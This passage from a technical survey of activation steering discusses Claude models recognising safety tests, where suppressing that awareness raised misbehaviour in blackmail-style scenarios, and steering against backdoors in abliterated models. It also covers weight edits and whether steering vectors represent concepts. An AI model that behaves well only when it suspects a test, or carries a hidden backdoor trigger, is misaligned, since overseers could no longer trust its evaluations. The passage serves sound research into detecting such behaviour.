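0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%

which is a tenth of the rate in real use.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that during a rather clumsy test of political sycophancy, the model replied "I think you're testing me" and asked for honesty about what was going on. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a set of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often mentioned that it was in a test. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic adds that awareness was probably high even where the model did not mention it. Leaving out the transcripts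 that mention a test would therefore not solve the problem.

As a remedy, Anthropic tried finding a direction for recognising tests, subtracting it and running the tests again. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety test report released with the model, covers honeypots, which offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave, and longer audits over several turns.

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, some of the directions were features from sparse autoencoders, and others came from contrast pairs that differed in whether an opening sentence called what followed a fiction or a real scenario. Two of the features that Anthropic examined were "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Both grew stronger during training and were active when the model read a series of emails designed to lure it into blackmail, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's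 being tested*.

Suppressing such features made the model mention being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. On alignment tests where the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, suppression raised it to roughly 8%. The good results therefore depended at least partly on something the steering removed.

Recognising tests doesn't explain all of the model's improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, his review of the system card, that the model also did better in parts of the evaluation that gave it too little context to tell a test from real use.

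Anthropic also included an experiment on inhibiting evaluation awareness in a later system card. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

### Hidden conduct or damage?

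Three things could explain why a model behaves worse once the direction is removed. The most natural explanation is that the model was behaving well because it recognized the test, so the steered model shows how it really behaves. But the vector might also have damaged the model, and a damaged model may follow its safety training less well. Or the vector may contain something besides recognition of the test, and removing that may have made the model behave worse.

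Random vectors are a good check for damage. If vectors of the same length don't change the rate of misconduct, a disturbance of that size isn't enough to explain the increase. Raj's random vectors matched for disruption would be an even better check.

Comparing a contrast direction with random vectors can't show whether the direction also encodes something besides the intended concept. The sycophancy vector in the SteerCheck experiments passed this comparison despite its side effects, and a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness could mislead researchers in the same way.

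A model might use the feature for "rationalism and AI safety" to recognise a test written by safety researchers, but also to work out what safe conduct would be. Suppressing the feature could therefore weaken both abilities.

A LessWrong discussion of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* raises the same possibility for Qwen. One commenter guesses that training has taught the model to associate the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, so subtracting a direction for evaluation by humans would also subtract some of both. Another participant had tried to separate the concepts mixed together in two directions by removing the component they shared before steering with either. This helps only if a researcher already suspects which unwanted concept is present.

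A more direct check would be to apply the same vector in a situation that the model already takes to be real. The vector would have no recognition of a test to remove, so the model's behavior should hardly change. If the behavior gets worse anyway, the vector is having some other effect. Such a situation is hard to find because researchers would have to know what the model takes to be real.

Hua's own project avoids this difficulty by training models to act differently in tests. The researcher then knows how the model behaves when it does not treat the situation as a test, and can check whether steering brings out that behaviour or a new kind of bad behaviour. The results would still not show which of these happens in Sonnet 4.5, because a deliberately trained difference may be easier to isolate than one that developed during ordinary training.

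The drop in how often the model mentions a test is ambiguous too. Steering might stop the model from writing about its suspicion without removing the suspicion. If so, the steered model would still behave as it does when it suspects a test, and 8% would be too low. If the vector also suppressed good behaviour that the model would show in real use, 8% would be too high. The increase is a reason to look more closely at the model, but 8% is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use.

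### Trying to switch off backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here the hidden behaviour certainly exists, and researchers hope steering can suppress it rather than reveal it.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) concerns "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the direction for refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Most come from individuals, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Because abliteration itself changes the weights, a user who compared such a model with the original would find differences even if the uploader had not added a backdoor.

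The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took their first direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* to detect models with hidden behaviour. Steering along it worked no better than using random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. The classifier directions in inference-time intervention and AxBench also steered badly, even though they detected well.

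A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but it is of little use for defence, at least until another method has found the trigger. A user worried about a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, and one who did could keep it out of the input.

That first step is unsolved. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. The trigger can also be a writing style instead of a fixed phrase. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes one that consists of writing the request in heavy youth slang. It also describes backdoors that an attacker trains so that the model's activations on poisoned inputs match those of a clean model. Contrasting activations would then show very little.

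Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, which agrees with Raj's results on GSM8K.

### A steering vector written into the weights

Abliteration edits weights, but its effect is the same as steering, and a few lines of algebra show why. In the last step of an MLP, the layer multiplies a list of internal values x by a matrix W and adds the result, Wx, to the residual stream. Now add to W a matrix of the form v uᵀ, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector v and the numbers in u say which multiple. The output becomes

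(W + v uᵀ)x = Wx + v(uᵀx) = Wx + (u · x)v

Because u · x is a single number, the edited layer adds the fixed direction v, multiplied by u · x, to its original output. This multiplier depends on the input, much like the varying strength that Heyman and Vandeputte trained, whereas in CAA the user chooses a constant.

A matrix of the form v uᵀ has rank 1, meaning all its columns lie along one line. Suiche notes in *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes* that abliteration, a rank-1 LoRA and removing a direction from the activations at runtime are the same operation applied in different places. The practical difference is that an edited model runs on ordinary software, without code to change activations during generation.

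In November 2026 this identity became the centre of a dispute about what AI models can do. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. The small model is known to repeat the same few lines, often until it reaches its token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

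Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the published logs. It has four steps.

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of the same reasoning that went round in circles.
2. It ran the texts through the small model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. Scaled to a length of 1, this mean difference is v.
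3. In each of two layers, 15 and 19, it picked the 64 columns of W that added most of v to the residual stream on looping text.
4. It replaced each of these columns, w, with w − 6(v · w)v.

A factor of 1 would remove the component along v. The factor here is 6, so a column that pushed the model towards looping now pushes it away five times as hard.

For example, let v be (0, 1), and let W have the columns (1, 2) and (1, 0). Only the first column has a component along v, so the edit changes only that column, to (1, −10). For x = (1, 3), the output changes from (4, 2) to (4, −10). For x = (0, 3), which doesn't use the first column, the output stays (3, 0). In the notation above, u is (−12, 0), so the multiplier is −12 for the first input and 0 for the second.

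The edit acts strongly when the layer is using the columns that feed the loop and does little otherwise. This is an advantage over a constant vector, which would push on both inputs.

### How much the edit gained

The table gives the results in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit |
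|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| Edited | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

Changing 0.016% of the weights produced these very large gains by removing a fault that had kept the model from finishing its answers, not by teaching it mathematics. The score for following instructions tripled for the same reason. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra raised the MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best (Maier, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*).

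The direction of the edit matters. On practice problems, the original model scored about 9%, and an edit along a random direction gave 12.5%. Removing the loop direction from every column in the two layers gave 33%, and the final choice of 64 columns per layer with a factor of 6 gave 55%. Each score comes from a different batch of problems, so small differences between them mean little.

It is less clear how reliably Astra can do this. The main result comes from a run that allowed up to 50 forward passes, each putting one batch of texts or problems through the small model. Takehi and colleagues made only one run for each budget, and more passes did not always help. The run with 25 passes scored only 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on IFEval, while a run with 10 scored 49.0% on IFEval.

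Takehi and colleagues present the edit as a sign that language models can read and write the weights of neural networks "natively". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that this mixes up two kinds of experiment. In some experiments, Astra read the raw numbers without tools, but only for networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. To repair Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, adds that a competent human researcher would have followed much the same steps, since they are close to the usual method for abliteration.

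Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed argument for this view in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. They show that the edit is a special case of activation steering in which the strength depends on the context. They call u the sensing vector because it determines how strongly the layer steers the model on a given input. Astra's method ties u to the columns of W, so only the choice of columns and the factor of 6 can vary. Wang and colleagues instead trained u while keeping the direction v fixed, which improved the edit further.

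Barry also kept v and looked for a better u, but without training. He recorded x for tokens deep inside a loop and for tokens well before one, then searched for the u with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

u · x ≤ −δ on looping tokens, and |u · x| ≤ ε on productive ones

Here δ is the smallest push away from looping he would accept, and ε is the most interference with productive reasoning he would accept. No u meets every condition, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly. Minimising the sum of absolute values makes most entries of u exactly zero, so the solution also determines which columns to edit.

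| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from the model's own text | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

The linear program did about as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. It also took minutes, whereas Astra found the direction in only 15 minutes but spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength.

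The direction in the last row comes from the small model's own answers instead of text from Astra. A simple repetition detector sorted the tokens in those answers into looping and productive ones, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' averages. This direction scored about four points worse on both mathematics tests. Wang and colleagues likewise found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially more effective direction than the model's real output.

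The contrast pairs may explain this. The two texts in each of Astra's pairs had the same subject and differed mainly in whether they repeated themselves. In real output, looping tokens come later than productive ones and from different points in the argument, so subtracting the averages also captures those differences. If this explanation is right, Astra's most useful contribution was writing good contrast pairs, of which it needed only four.

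Barry reports that an ordinary steering vector can have the same effect as the edit. Maier points out that there is still no comparison with simpler ways to stop a model from looping, such as different decoding settings. A repetition penalty like the one in DoLa would be an obvious choice.

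## One vector that steers four tasks: does a steering vector stand for a concept?

Adding a vector may make a model flatter its users, but that vector may not be the model's representation of flattery. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the output, but Anthropic's attempt to suppress evaluation awareness depends on its vectors representing that concept.

Hewitt (2026) gives two counterexamples in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In the first, a single vector steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the multiplier. In the second, two vectors each steer a model towards one task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt concludes that researchers should not rely on the hypothesis when they interpret models or try to make them safe. The experiments are strong evidence against inferring a concept from successful steering,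 but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself.

### What the inference assumes

In a July 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the internals of neural networks, Chris Olah of Anthropic described two properties of linear representations. The first, composition as addition, means that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, means that a stronger or more certain concept has a longer vector in the same direction. For example, the Monday vector should be shorter if a text is only possibly about Monday.

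If both properties hold and a steering vector stands for one concept, its effects should be easy to predict. Adding a vector for formality and one for French should produce formal French, and a larger multiplier should strengthen the behaviour.

Olah's definition allows a concept to have more than one dimension, so the circle of weekdays does not necessarily contradict it. But vectors can interfere with each other even when every concept is linear. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that the directions of three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. If the directions are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87), adding (2, 0) to an activation strengthens the first concept by 2, but it also strengthens the second by 1 and weakens the third by 1.

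Addition also leaves out how concepts relate to each other. The vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" have the same sum whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue that success in finding feature vectors is incomplete without knowing whether and how networks combine them to represent such relationships.

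### Hewitt's two experiments

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. The training raises the probability of the desired responses, while a KL divergence penalty limits how far the model's predictions move. One of the four tasks is negative sentiment. For example, the model writes a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and another language model judges whether they are negative.

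In the first experiment, Hewitt found one vector v and four multipliers such that scaling v by each multiplier steers the model towards a different task and none of the others. This violates intensity as scaling, because a longer vector should strengthen a behaviour, not replace it with another.

In the second case, one vector steers the model towards task 1 and another steers it towards task 2, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated task 3. This violates composition as addition, under which the sum should steer the model towards a mixture of tasks 1 and 2.

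Nonlinear layers can produce such results. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and the later layers produce three behaviours with these strengths:

A = max(0, x − 2y), B = max(0, y − 2x), C = max(0, x + y − 1.5)

Starting from (0, 0), adding (1, 0) produces only A and adding (0, 1) produces only B. Adding both gives (1, 1), which produces only C.

### Nonlinear concepts or mixed vectors?

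The second result could also occur if the model represented every concept linearly and the trained vectors were mixtures. Suppose each concept has its own direction and a behaviour appears only when its component is above 2.5:

| Vector added | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| v₂ | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Here v₁ produces only the first behaviour, v₂ produces only the second, and their sum produces only the third. The concepts combine by addition throughout, but neither vector stands for a single concept.

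A mixture can also explain one vector with four effects. Suppose the model has four possible responses, whose logits start at −5, −20, −45 and −80 and rise by 10, 20, 30 and 40 per unit of multiplier:

| Multiplier | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −40 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 35 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

At each multiplier, a different response has the highest logit and gets a probability of about 99%. This is an extreme version of what happened to "ceremony" and "bride" in the earlier wedding example.

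The explanation works only if the responses compete. Hewitt's tasks may not, since a negative tone is compatible with many other properties of a text. If they don't, a later layer has to switch one behaviour off as another appears, which would be the "highly non-linear processing" that Hewitt infers. One could test whether a trained vector is a mixture by measuring its component along each task's mean-difference vector. A mixture should have a noticeable component for every task it can steer.

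Under either explanation, someone who tested Hewitt's vector at only one multiplier would see it steer one task well and could wrongly conclude that it represented that task.

### Are ordinary steering vectors like this?

Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, much as Subramani and colleagues trained vectors to make GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences. Averaging activation differences does not select for a second, unrelated effect at another strength. The experiments therefore show that such directions exist, but not how often averaging produces one.

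Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to call mean differences or sparse autoencoder features more natural than trained vectors. Trained vectors steer better and have fewer side effects, and an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely, and accepts that some definition may exclude the counterexamples.

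The AxBench results support Hewitt on steering quality, but better steering doesn't by itself make a vector more natural. One possible criterion for naturalness is that the model's activations point further along the vector when the concept is present. A mean-difference vector always meets this criterion on average over its own training examples, while a trained vector may not. But the criterion isn't sufficient, because activations on texts about apple trees would also point further along a vector for gardening advice.

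The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how much to rely on it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* states that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the linear view. Hewitt objects to assuming linearity in cases nobody has tested, but accepts that adding vectors and using linear classifiers both work well, that high-level concepts are often easy to read from activations, and that some directions may be truly linear.

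Tests of ordinary steering vectors have also failed to find the expected concepts in them. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If a vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should be among its strongest components. It was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance.

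This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test depends on the features' labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen found can be misleading. Also, sparse autoencoders learn to decompose whole activations, and may not decompose a difference between two activations in the same way.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

In 2024, jacob g w, a researcher mentored by Alex Turner, also reported finding steering vectors at right angles to each other that produced very similar behaviour. If they all steer equally well, we cannot tell from steering which one, if any, is the model's own representation of the concept.

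Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small multipliers, adding a vector v changes the logits by approximately

change in logits ≈ multiplier × J v

where J is a matrix that records how each logit responds to each number in the activation. If J v₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of an activation's two numbers, (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same effect even though they are at right angles. So does (−1, 3), which points partly away from (2, 0).

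A real model may have no direction with exactly zero effect. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 logits and only 4,096 numbers in each activation, so every direction could change at least one logit slightly. In practice, the argument needs only directions with very small effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they compared the mean difference from 50 pairs with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average trait scores of the texts they produced never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. However, two vectors that barely steered the model would also produce similar scores, so a small difference is meaningful only where both vectors have a clear effect.

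### What a model says about risk and what it does

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) derives its vectors from data, so they are a better guide to ordinary steering than Hewitt's. The paper makes vectors for risk-taking in nine ways, adds them to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tests whether each vector changes the model's self-reported appetite for risk, its behavior in a risky task, or both.

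The two tasks come from psychology. In one, the model chooses how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Going further brings larger rewards but a greater risk of loss. The self-reports came from two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks.

The nine methods fall into four groups by the material behind them:

- Task instructions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" and its opposite.
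- The model's own choices, comparing situations in which it would turn over many cards with those in which it would turn over few.
- Descriptions of people who seek or avoid risk, with no mention of the task.
- Profiles on the Big Five personality traits, with no mention of risk.

For each vector, Kocielnik and colleagues measured the difference between adding and subtracting it, then divided this by the standard deviation of the differences that random vectors produced. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random vectors, in the intended direction. The table shows the median for each group.

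| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of the 40 behaviour tests. Vectors from the model's own choices passed in all 16 behaviour tests but had little effect on self-report. Making a model describe itself as a risk-taker therefore did not make it take more risks, even when the strength was raised up to eightfold.

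Only task instructions changed both, but this may be because an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to choose a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues made 12 vectors for such shortcuts, including quantities and the wording of the task, and removed their directions from the steering vectors. This left 32% of the task-instruction vectors' effect on behaviour, too little to pass the threshold at any strength, and 74% of the effect of the vectors made from the model's own choices.

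Those vectors don't seem to represent risk-taking in general either. On the task they were not made from, they had only 7% of their original effect.

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. Removing the directions of one kind from vectors of the other kind left 92% to 102% of their effect. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-report and behaviour lies in the model's representations. Another possible explanation is that each vector worked best on tests that resembled its source. For example, a description of an adventurous person resembles a questionnaire item, and one choice about cards resembles another. The weak transfer between the two tasks fits this explanation.

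Unlike Hewitt's vectors, these ones mostly combined as addition predicts. Kocielnik and colleagues blended a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report:

blend = (1 − β) × behaviour vector + β × self-report vector

The researchers rescaled the blend to a standard length and varied β from 0.3 to 0.7. Behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could report more caution while taking more risks. These percentages count only the direction of each change, so they don't show that the sizes of the effects add up.

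These experiments measured behaviour as probabilities for single decisions, and an agent making a long series of decisions might respond differently. The results are still a warning for CAA, because many of its contrast pairs ask the model what it would prefer or agree to, which is close to self-report. A vector made from questions about accepting shutdown could change the model's answers to them without changing what it does when someone tries to shut it down.

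### Testing whether a vector stands for a concept

Hewitt's four-task vector could easily pass a comparison with random or shuffled vectors at any of its four multipliers, but that wouldn't be enough to show that it stands for a concept. Good separation between the positive and negative activations isn't enough either, because a nuisance feature can also produce it.

Testing several multipliers would reveal more, as long as the tests also measure behaviours other than the intended one. Measuring only negative sentiment would show just that the effect of Hewitt's vector faded at other strengths, which might look like ordinary damage from too much steering. However, the effect of a genuine concept vector need not grow in proportion to the multiplier. Adding 5, 10 or 20 times (1, 0) to the activation (0, 10) turns it by 27, 45 or 63 degrees, so doubling the multiplier does not double the angle.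 For this reason, *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* argues for setting the angle and length of the steered activation separately.

Adding vectors tests the other property. If vectors for formality and French each work alone, their sum should produce formal French, and a researcher can repeat the test by pairing a vector with several unrelated ones. A failure alone would be hard to interpret, because the combined vector may be too strong. Rescaling the sum, as Kocielnik and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

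Changing the task is probably the most useful test for vectors made from contrast pairs. A vector for risk-taking should work in tasks involving cards, balloons and investments, and should affect the model's actions as well as its questionnaire answers. It should also keep most of its effect after the researcher removes likely shortcuts, such as a preference for large numbers. Vectors made from different material should have similar effects across these tests, even if they point in different directions.

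Passing every test would make it much more likely that the vector affects the intended concept, though another vector might do so equally well. For a developer who only wants less sycophantic answers, testing those answers and checking for side effects may be enough. Hewitt likewise recommends strong evaluations over assumptions about what a direction means. Researchers who suppress evaluation awareness need the other tests as well.
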